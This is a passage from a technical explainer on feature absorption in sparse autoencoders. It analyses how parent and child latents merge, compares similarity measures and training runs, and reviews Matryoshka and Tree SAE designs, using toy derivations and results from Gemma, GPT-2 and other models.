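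In toy SAEs with enough latents, by contrast, combining two features activated nearly the same latents as the two features did separately. But the toy features occurred independently, so none was nested within another and there was no incentive for absorption. Absorption could therefore explain the difference between toy and real SAEs, but so could other factors.

### What a near-zero value can show

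Bolik and colleagues then examined the lost latents' values before the nonlinearity. A clearly negative value would suggest that something in the activation vector suppresses the latent, while a value near zero would suggest that the latent's direction is absent from the vector. They focused on lost latents that had fired at an earlier layer. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of these had values near zero on the noun.

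Complete absorption would produce the same result. In the two-feature construction, the parent's pre-ReLU value on the child's input is 1 − δ, which is zero at δ = 1. The Gemma SAEs have a threshold for each latent, and "near zero" means within that threshold of zero. A parent's latent would therefore enter the near-zero range as soon as absorption stopped it from firing, even before δ reached 1.

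The value would also be zero if the network had stopped representing the parent feature on that token, so a researcher can't tell from the 80% figure whether another latent has taken over the feature or the feature is no longer there. To find out, they would need to check whether the feature is still present in the noun's activation vector and, if so, which latents now supply it.

A negative value wouldn't rule out absorption either, because a silent parent's encoder may subtract more of the child's direction than is needed to keep the parent silent. In Mistral 7B, almost all of the lost latents that had fired earlier had clearly negative values, which is still compatible with absorption.

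### Low overlap without absorption

Related concepts can share few latents even in a faithful dictionary. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2 2B to compare 18 water words with matching temperatures, such as "boiling water" with 100 °C. For each concept, they took the 20 latents whose average activation rose most on text that expressed it. These sets are smaller than full signatures, but the researchers compared them in the same way.

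The average overlap was 0.016 for matching pairs and 0.012 for mismatched ones. A pair that shares one latent out of 20 scores 0.026, so most pairs shared one latent or none. "Boiling water" and 100 °C shared none. When a pair did share a latent, it was usually a general one, such as a latent for temperature measurements.

Absorption could explain this if both concepts were children of "very hot" and each child's latent had absorbed it. But the concepts don't seem to share a strong direction in the network. Cowley and colleagues compared the difference between the vectors for "icy water" and "boiling water" with the difference between those for 1 °C and 100 °C, and did the same for other pairs. The average cosine between corresponding differences was only 0.07. They computed these vectors without an SAE, so absorption can't have lowered that figure.

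The relation appeared in how the concepts were arranged. Changes that were similar among the water words tended to be similar among the temperatures, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with about 0.31 when the labels were shuffled. Two sets of concepts can have the same arrangement in different parts of the space, and there is no reason to expect an SAE to give such concepts a common latent.

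### Matching a faithful dictionary with an absorbed one

Comparing dictionaries involves deciding which latents correspond. Suppose one dictionary is faithful and another, trained on the same network, has completely absorbed the parent into the child. With the parent alone on 20% of inputs and both features on 5%, corresponding latents have these similarities:

| Latent | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Activation cosine |
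|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Child | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

The parent's latents write in the same direction, so matching by decoder hides the fact that they fire on different inputs. Matching by activation hides the change in the child's direction, because the child's latents fire on the same inputs.

Many researchers count a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match, and every pair in the table passes. A latent like "short" would pass easily because its own feature is about eight times as strong as its parent, so absorbing the parent leaves a decoder cosine of 0.99 with the faithful version. Cutoffs for overlap in firing can be just as loose. Under the one in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a parent's latent would count as novel only if it lost more than 90% of its firings.

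### Causal similarity

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* compares decoder and activation similarity with a third measure, causal similarity, which is based on what each latent does to the model's output. Write $F(x)$ for the output when the activation vector is $x$. Removing latent $j$, with activation $z_j$ and unit decoder direction $d_j$, changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = F(x - z_j d_j) - F(x).$$

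Causal similarity is the cosine between two latents' changes, taken over all inputs:

$$\frac{E[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{E[|e_j|^2]\,E[|e_k|^2]}}.$$

The paper proves that decoder and activation similarity can take opposite extremes even when reconstruction is perfect. In one case, a single direction varies in strength, and one latent fires when the direction is weak while another fires when it is strong. These two latents have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation cosine of 0. In the other case, two perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength, and each has its own latent. The decoder cosine is then 0 and the activation cosine is 1.

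Causal similarity combines the two. If removing a latent changes the output linearly, through a matrix $J$ that is the same for every input, then

$$\text{causal similarity} = \text{activation cosine} \times \cos(J d_j, J d_k).$$

For a real model, this is a first-order approximation that is most accurate when each latent contributes little. The matrix matters because later layers may respond similarly to perpendicular directions, or differently to nearly parallel ones.

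When a child latent completely absorbs its parent, the two never fire together, so their activation cosine and first-order causal similarity are both zero. Their exact causal similarity is also zero, because removing an inactive latent changes nothing. Yet removing the "short" latent removes the information that "short" starts with S, and removing the main S latent does the same for other words that start with S. Causal similarity doesn't capture this shared effect because it only compares effects on the same input.

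Causal similarity may not distinguish the absorbed pair from a faithful one either. If $J$ preserves angles, the causal similarity in the construction is 0 at δ = 0, about 0.11 at δ = 0.5 and 0 again at δ = 1. The faithful pair (δ = 0) scores 0 because its directions are perpendicular, and the fully absorbed pair (δ = 1) scores 0 because its features never fire together. If the output instead responds identically to both features, complete absorption lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.

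### Recovering the absorbed fraction

One-to-one matching can't show when the role of a single latent in one dictionary is split between two latents in another. To allow for this, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

Each latent has a mass proportional to its energy (its average squared activation), and each dictionary's masses sum to one. A transport plan assigns all of one dictionary's mass to latents in the other. The mismatch between two latents is twice the difference between 1 and their activation cosine, so it is small for latents that fire alike. The method minimizes the average mismatch, weighted by the mass assigned to each pair, plus a small penalty that spreads the mass more evenly.

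In the example, the faithful parent and child have energies of 0.25 and 0.05. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent's energy is 0.20 and the child's is 0.10, because the child's activation has grown to $\sqrt{2}$. Without the spreading penalty, and before dividing by the total of 0.30, the best plan is:

| | Absorbed dictionary: parent | Absorbed dictionary: child |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful dictionary: parent | 0.20 | 0.05 |
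| Faithful dictionary: child | 0 | 0.05 |

The plan sends 0.05 of the parent's 0.25, or 20%, to the absorbing child. The paper proves that this fraction, φ, is always the share of the parent's energy that came from the child's inputs. The absorbed share δ is 1 here, but φ is only 0.2 because the child occurs on a fifth of the parent's inputs. For a rare child such as "short", φ would be tiny even under complete absorption.

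The proof assumes that absorption is complete, the features are perpendicular, and their strengths stay in a fixed ratio wherever both occur. It covers only these two latents in each dictionary, whereas in practice thousands of others compete for the same mass. Its result is exact only as the spreading penalty approaches zero.

The result can fail when costs are based on causal similarity. In the paper's counterexample, the parent and child push the output in opposite directions, and the parent's effect is twice as strong. The absorbing latent therefore pushes the output in the opposite direction from the faithful child, so the plan pairs the faithful child with the other dictionary's parent as much as possible.

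The method also needs a faithful dictionary for comparison, because it detects only differences in absorption between two dictionaries. If both had absorbed the same child, the plan would match each latent with its counterpart and show no absorption.

The paper's experiments compare training runs and don't test for absorption. In one example from a small model trained on children's stories, two latents both fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's mass. Absorption could create such an imbalance, but so could splitting or one latent being broader.

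### Close matches across widths

In practice, decoder and activation similarity often agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 small dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, one measure explained 87% of the variance in the other.

This doesn't contradict the proof, which shows only what is possible. When two latents from different dictionaries have similar directions, they have usually learned the same feature, so they fire on the same inputs. The dictionaries are trained separately, so nothing discourages this. Within one dictionary, two latents that write similar directions on the same inputs are partly redundant, and sparsity favours activating only one of them.

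The relationship between decoder cosine and activation cosine can therefore reverse for a parent and child in the same dictionary. In the construction, absorption raises decoder cosine and lowers activation cosine, even where decoder cosine is above 0.5. Many absorbed pairs, such as those in the first-letter test, would also have decoder cosines far below 0.5.

Leask and colleagues used decoder cosine to find out what a larger dictionary adds to a smaller one. They called a latent in the larger dictionary novel if its cosine with every latent in the smaller one was below a threshold. They called the rest reconstruction latents, meaning that they mostly repeat information already in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, they set the threshold at 0.7 because adding latents below it to the smaller dictionary tended to improve reconstruction, while adding latents above it tended to worsen reconstruction.

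Absorption can change whether a latent from the larger dictionary counts as a novel latent or a reconstruction latent. Suppose the smaller dictionary has a latent for the parent $f_1$ but none for the child, and the child's inputs are $f_1 + m f_2$. A faithful child latent has a cosine of 0 with the parent latent, so it counts as novel. A child latent that has absorbed the parent has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+m^2}$, so it counts as a reconstruction latent if $m$ is below about 1.02, even though it adds the same new concept.

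The construction also predicts that adding the absorbing latent helps only if $m$ is above 1, which corresponds to a cosine below 0.71. The smaller dictionary initially misses $m f_2$, for a squared error of $m^2$. After the addition, it includes the parent twice, for a squared error of 1. The cosine cutoff is very close to the GPT-2 threshold, but the researchers used 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

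Some latents in the larger dictionary closely matched several in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues interpret these as combinations, such as "blue square". They also trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a larger one, and it split an "Einstein" latent into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. A latent that had absorbed several parent features would give the same results. To detect absorption, one would need to check whether the "scientist" latent still fires on "Einstein".

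### Differences between training runs

Even dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ widely. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* changed only the random starting weights. It paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160m (about 32,000 latents per dictionary) and 30% for Llama 3 8B (about 131,000).

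Absorption could cause some parents to fail this test. Suppose the S latents in two runs have each absorbed 79 children like "short", with no child in common. Their decoder directions would be identical, but each encoder would subtract a different set of children, so the cosine between the encoders would be about 0.47. The two S latents would therefore count as different features under the rule.

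However, the paper argues that absorption is not the main reason that runs differ. Runs shared fewer latents when more latents could fire on each input, and shared more when training lasted longer. Absorption should have the opposite effect in both cases, since it is more common in sparser dictionaries and increases with training. Runs also shared fewer latents in wider dictionaries, which is consistent with absorption. The paper found no absorption in its own SAEs, but cautions that the available test was designed for a different part of the network.

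A larger comparison found more agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the lower ones, because the model was different and a match required only a decoder cosine of 0.7, not agreement between encoder and decoder.

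The latents that almost never reappeared often activated on word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. They varied individually between runs, but together they covered much the same subspace. Absorption can produce this pattern on a small scale. The directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ span the same plane as $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$, so comparing subspaces would show no difference between a faithful pair and an absorbed one.

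In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect on the output of image encoders. Li used decoder cosine to match each latent to one from another training run, then removed the two separately and compared the changes in output. Removing the match closely reproduced the effect of removing the original latent for 12–70% of pairs, depending on the network, layer and dictionary width.

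Li could predict most of these outcomes from what the two latents add at the layer where the SAE operates. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first latent's, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation cosine, and $r$ the ratio of the latents' root-mean-square activations. A pair passes if this error is at most 0.25.

For a faithful parent and its counterpart in a completely absorbed dictionary, $c = 1$ and both $\rho$ and $r$ equal $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$, so the error is $\varphi$. The pair fails once the absorbed children account for more than a quarter of the parent's energy. For the child, the error is $1/m^2$, so the pair fails if the child's own feature is less than twice as strong as its parent. A "short" latent would pass, with an error of about 0.015. Li did not measure absorption, so we don't know how many of the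 failures absorption caused.

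## Ways to measure similarity that allow for absorption

Absorption moves the parent's direction from one latent to another but leaves it in the reconstruction. A measure that sums that direction over all active latents should therefore give the same result whichever latent supplies it. Researchers can also keep the usual measures and train a different kind of dictionary in which parent latents keep firing.

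### Counting the parent wherever it appears

Let $p$ be a vector of length one along the parent's direction. A latent with activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ adds $z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$ along $p$, so the parent's total presence in the reconstruction is

$$P(x) = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot p).$$

On the child's input in the two-feature construction, the parent's latent adds 1 − δ and the child's latent adds δ. The total is 1 for every δ. It is also 1 when the parent occurs alone, and 0 when neither feature is there. Suppose the parent counts as present whenever $P$ is above 0.5. The co-occurrence measures then return to the values they have in a faithful dictionary:

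| Measure | Parent's latent, δ = 0 | Parent's latent, δ = 1 | Parent's presence, any δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.40 | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| Activation cosine | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

This result is derived for the toy model, not shown by experiment, but it fits the activations that Chanin and colleagues published for their trained toy SAEs. In the run where absorption stopped at δ = 0.78, the parent had strengths of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75 on three of the child's inputs. With the decoder directions that this δ implies, the parent's presence on those inputs is 1.00, 0.90 and 0.77.

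Unlike a cosine, coverage based on presence still shows which concept is more general. The parent is present on all the child's inputs, while the child's latent fires on only a fifth of the parent's. This works only if we measure presence for the parent and firing for the child. An absorbing child's decoder direction contains the parent, so child presence computed from that direction would be high even on inputs that contain only the parent.

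Two published methods use nearly the same sum for other purposes. Chanin and colleagues suggest a version of the first-letter test that doesn't use ablation. In this version, an absorbing latent must supply at least a minimum share of the letter's direction, and each main latent may supply only a limited share. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits the output of a linear probe for deception into contributions from individual latents. No published work seems to have tested whether presence recovers parent-child pairs that ordinary coverage misses.

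### Interference and false presence

Other latents also contribute to the sum. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.02. If 58 unrelated latents fire as strongly as the parent's latent would, their contributions partly cancel and leave noise of about 0.16, which is small enough for a threshold of 0.5 to work. If they fire five times as strongly, as the "short" latent does, the noise is about 0.8 and can cause the parent to be missed or falsely detected. Real decoder directions are not random, so the noise could be larger.

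A probe direction helps because training pushes it away from features that would confuse the classifier. The parent latent's decoder direction is easier to obtain and is correct in the construction, but the main S latent's decoder direction has a cosine of only about 0.6 with the probe for S. With either direction, the threshold should be set using inputs known to lack the parent. The sum must also include negative contributions. SAEBench's absorption score excludes them, so it can indicate absorption even when the reconstruction is exact.

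A different error arises when the child occurs without its parent, because the absorbing latent still adds the parent's direction. In the toy run with exceptions, the parent's presence on such inputs is 0.30, safely below the threshold. But if the child's own feature is $m$ times as strong as the parent's and absorption is complete, the false presence is $m^2/(1+m^2)$, which is 0.99 for a latent like "short", with $m$ around 8.

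A latent for "home" in several languages could produce this error if it had absorbed "starts with H", because it also fires on "zuhause". The error can be detected by projecting both the network's original activation vector and the reconstruction onto $p$. If the reconstruction contains the parent and the original vector does not, the dictionary has added it. The projection of the original vector is therefore the safer basis for coverage, but the sum over latents is still needed to find out which latents supply the parent.

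### The reconstruction score

Cao and colleagues propose a score based on directions. They designed it to remove false parents, but it also turns out not to depend on the absorbed share. They train a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child's latent fires from all other tokens, and treat the probe direction $d_c^*$ as the child's true direction. With decoder directions $d_p$ for the parent and $d_c$ for the child, the score is

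$$\min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p).$$

It is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the child concept.

Suppose the probe's direction is the whole concept, $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The parent's decoder direction is $f_1$, so its term is 0.71 for every δ. The child's term rises from 0.71 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1, so the smaller of the two is always 0.71.

A probe may find a different direction, depending on its negative examples and training method. If the negatives include inputs with only the parent, $f_2$ is all that separates them from the child's inputs. A classifier that maximizes the gap between the two groups will use $f_2$ alone, and the score is 0 for every δ, which would reject a true pair. A simpler probe that subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one gives 0.62 at the usual toy rates. This rises to 0.70 if the parent occurs on 1% of inputs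 and the child on 0.01%, because few negatives then contain the parent. Absorption doesn't affect the score in any of these cases, but the score does depend on whether the probe's direction matches the whole-concept reading or the difference reading.

The probes that Cao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small seem to keep part of the parent latent's direction. The time-word latent, the parent of the "Monday" latent, had the third-highest match with the "Monday" probe out of about 24,600 latents. But the latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens, and so fires whenever many other latents do, matched those latents' probes poorly. Using the child latent's encoder direction instead of a probe would take less compute, but training pushes that direction to be nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction, so every parent-child pair would score close to zero.

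The score can't replace coverage. The second-best match with the "Monday" probe was a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", which is not a parent of "Monday". Cao and colleagues therefore require both a good score and high coverage, but pairs with complete absorption still fail on coverage. Coverage based on presence might work instead. Strong children are another difficulty. For a child like "short", the whole-concept direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the parent, and Cao and colleagues' stricter test requires both latents to be among the probe's five best matches.

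### Treating mutual exclusion as a relation

The Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues fit to latents treats an unusual lack of joint firing as evidence of a relation, just like frequent joint firing. It sets $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't, and gives a pattern of firing the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the association that remains between two latents after the model has allowed for all the others, so two latents should not have a strong coupling just because they share a topic that a third latent already captures.

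With only two latents, the coupling has a simple form:

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\log\frac{P(\text{both fire})\,P(\text{neither fires})}{P(\text{only the parent's fires})\,P(\text{only the child's fires})}.$$

In a faithful dictionary, the child's latent never fires without the parent's, so the coupling $J$ is $+\infty$. After complete absorption, the two latents never fire together, so $J$ is $-\infty$. The coupling is therefore strong in both cases. In practice, a penalty on large couplings keeps them finite, and it also shrinks the couplings of rare latents, for which the data contain little evidence.

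Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings by predicting whether each latent fires from the firing of the others. They then group latents by coupling strength and check whether each group's activations vary in only a few directions. In a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

Five measures were also compared on colours, days and temperature, using the three latents that best represented each concept. A good measure should give high scores within each set of three and low scores between sets. Ising couplings and the conditional probability of joint firing separated the sets most clearly. Decoder cosine and the correlation between activations did not separate them clearly, and pointwise mutual information was not among the best.

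This comparison is limited evidence about absorption. It covers nine latents, and only nine pairs of them belong to the same concept. None of the three concepts is a hierarchy, and the comparison left out geography, which the researchers describe as a tree. Conditional probability is essentially coverage, and it could not have done so well if the related latents had never fired together. The test therefore provides little evidence about pairs that absorption has separated completely.

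Siblings such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" also have a negative coupling, even in a faithful dictionary, so the coupling alone can't distinguish them from an absorbed parent and child. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of grouping unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of concepts, and they regard it as a workaround until better dictionaries exist.

### Comparing effects through a second dictionary

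Unlike most exclusive pairs, an absorbed parent and child both write the parent's direction, so removing either should have similar effects later in the network, though on different inputs. Causal similarity doesn't detect this because it compares effects on the same input.

One proposed test ablates latents in one dictionary, one at a time, and records how each ablation changes every latent in a second dictionary at a later layer. It then looks for pairs of latents in the first dictionary that have similar effects but never fire on the same token.

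Suppose that, in the construction, the first dictionary has completely absorbed the parent and the second is faithful. Ablating the first dictionary's child latent lowers both latents in the second, while ablating its parent latent lowers only the second's parent latent. The cosine between the two lists of changes is 0.71, compared with 0 if the first dictionary were faithful. But if the second dictionary has the same absorption, each ablation affects a different latent and the cosine is again 0, so the test works only when the two dictionaries have different errors.

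Researchers tried this on Gemma 2 2B with a pair of Gemma Scope dictionaries, without success. The similarity scores did not divide into two groups, and pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both ends of the range. Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated. Others had not fired together in about a million prompts, but did so when the researchers wrote a suitable one. Latents for single tokens are also a problem. The latents for "Barack" and "Obama" can't fire on the same token and probably have similar effects, but neither has absorbed the other. The researchers judged by eye which pairs were absorbed, so errors in those labels may partly explain the failure. A test on letters with measured absorption rates would be more informative.

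### Borrowing the parent from a narrower dictionary

Narrow dictionaries absorb less, so one can compare the parent's latent from a narrow dictionary with the child's from a wide one. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on words for girls and women, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own latent. Measuring coverage within the larger dictionary would miss the relation between these two latents, but it would show up in how much of the larger dictionary's "Lily" latent is covered by the smaller one's general latent.

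Bussmann and colleagues build trees across dictionary sizes in this way, using a score based on activation cosine over the child's inputs. They present the trees as a tool for exploring possible absorption, not as a full map of the model. The borrowed parent latent is also distorted, because feature hedging mixes child features that have no latent of their own into the latents of a narrow dictionary. In the construction, the only latent in a one-latent dictionary fires on all the parent's inputs, so its coverage is correct, but its direction tilts about 13° towards the child.

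### Training parents to keep firing

Matryoshka SAEs nest narrow dictionaries inside wider ones. The version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents in five nested levels, the smallest of which contains the first 2,048. Each level must reconstruct the input using only the latents it contains, and training minimizes the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

This discourages absorption when the parent's latent is in an inner level and the child's is outside it. On the child's input, the inner level can produce only $(1-\delta) f_1$, so its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. The 1 is unavoidable because this level has no latent for the child, while the $\delta^2$ comes from absorption. In an ordinary SAE, absorption adds no error because the child's latent makes up the difference. With a small sparsity penalty, the reduction in the penalty from absorption outweighs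 the added error only when δ is close to zero. Absorption is not discouraged in this way if parent and child first enter at the same level, since no level then contains one without the other.

At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, and one main latent per letter was enough on average instead of three. Bussmann and colleagues also found that each latent's highest decoder cosine with another latent was considerably lower on average. Both kinds of distortion therefore seem to shrink, although this average is weak evidence about particular parents and children. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of their eight metrics at typical sparsities.

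The Matryoshka SAE has moderate drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues found that giving the inner levels less weight improved the language model's predictions from the reconstruction but increased absorption. Using three levels instead of five had a similar effect.

A less visible drawback is hedging, which occurs because each inner level is a narrow dictionary. In the construction, if an inner level with a single latent entirely determines the parent latent's direction, that latent tilts 13° towards the child. The child's latent learns to reconstruct the remainder, which is perpendicular to the parent latent. The decoder cosine between the two latents is 0, as it should be, but both directions are wrong by 13°.

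*Feature Hedging* proposes weighting the inner levels so that absorption and hedging, which change the parent's encoder in opposite directions, might cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both standard and Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, and absorption stayed low. But no single weight suits every feature, so some parents will still show absorption and others will still show hedging.

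### Parents that fire by design

Cao and colleagues go further with their Tree SAE, which assigns each latent in the later layers of a tree to a parent and sets the latent's activation to zero whenever that parent is inactive. A parent can't be completely absorbed by its assigned child, because the child can't be active without it. This rule alone would still let the parent's activation shrink almost to zero, but the training loss requires the upper layers of the tree to reconstruct the input without the lower ones, which penalizes partial absorption as in a Matryoshka SAE.

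The gate protects only one parent per child. "Short" is a child of both "starts with S" and "adjective". If the tree places the latent for "short" under "adjective", only the training loss discourages that latent from absorbing the S direction.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had much less than TopK SAEs. The average highest decoder cosine of Tree SAEs was slightly above that of Matryoshka SAEs and well below that of TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations better than either, but they had more latents that never fire (dead latents), because a child assigned to an unsuitable parent gets no chance to learn. During training, Cao and colleagues repeatedly moved such latents to parents with large errors. In one test, this brought the share of dead latents close to zero, compared with 8% in one layer without the reassignment. They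 still list dead latents as a limitation.

Coverage is no longer evidence that two latents are related in such a dictionary, because the gate forces every assigned pair to have perfect coverage, even the one that places a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" under time words. Cao and colleagues instead tested the pairs with probes and found that far more passed in Tree SAEs than in the alternatives. This is better evidence than coverage, but the probes test whether the parent's direction aligns with the child concept, which the Tree SAE loss also encourages, although some assigned pairs still failed.

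Matryoshka training doesn't impose particular pairs, so coverage is still somewhat useful there. But it favours early latents that fire often, which can cover many unrelated latents. With either design, evidence for a parent-child link has to come from something that training did not reward, such as labelled examples of both concepts.

### Checking one suspected pair

The S latent and the "short" latent in Gemma Scope show how the measures can be used together on a single pair. The table gives the results expected under each of four explanations. "Parent probe" means a classifier for the parent concept, applied to the child's inputs.

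| Explanation | Coverage | Decoder cosine | Parent probe | Ablating the child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful parent and child | Near 1 | Same as between the features | Detects the parent | Little effect on the parent concept |
| Complete absorption | 0 | Raised, sometimes only slightly | Detects the parent | Weakens the parent concept |
| Exclusive siblings | 0 | Can be high | Does not detect it | Little effect on the other sibling |
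| Unrelated concepts | Chance level | Usually low | Detects it at chance level | Little effect |

**Coverage.** The S latent did not fire on "short", but this could be chance if there are too few examples. If the S latent fires on 3% of tokens, it would fire on none of 100 occurrences of an unrelated word about 5% of the time, and almost never on none of 300. If it fires on none of 300 occurrences, the main explanations left are absorption and mutual exclusion.

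The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction for S, and the main S latent's has a cosine of about 0.6. If the two latents share only this probe direction, the cosine between their decoder directions is about 0.12 × 0.6, or 0.07, so a low decoder cosine is not enough reason to stop checking.

The probe detects the letter S in the activation vector for "short", which rules out the two lower rows of the table. A stricter test would leave "short" and its variants out of the probe's training examples, so that the probe can't learn them as special cases. The next step is to find which latents supply the S. Here the "short" latent supplies roughly the usual amount by itself.

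**Ablation.** A latent can supply a direction that the model doesn't use. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found a correlation of 0.66 between a latent's cosine with its target and how specifically ablating that latent affected the target. Some latents with a matching direction had no specific effect. For "short", ablating its own latent weakened the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent did.

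An ablation also needs a control. Zhang and colleagues added parent directions to the activations of Pythia-160m, which raised the model's scores for words naming the parent category, but adding child directions had the same median effect. An effect on the parent concept may therefore come from any part of the child's direction. Chanin and colleagues ruled this out for "short" by repeating the ablation without the S component.

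The same steps apply to "dog" and "animal", with a prompt that asks for the category and examples that exclude hot dogs. Each pair needs its own labelled data, and a dictionary of 16,000 latents contains about 130 million pairs. Presence and Ising couplings take little enough compute to use for picking candidates from a larger set, but someone would still have to check each candidate this way.
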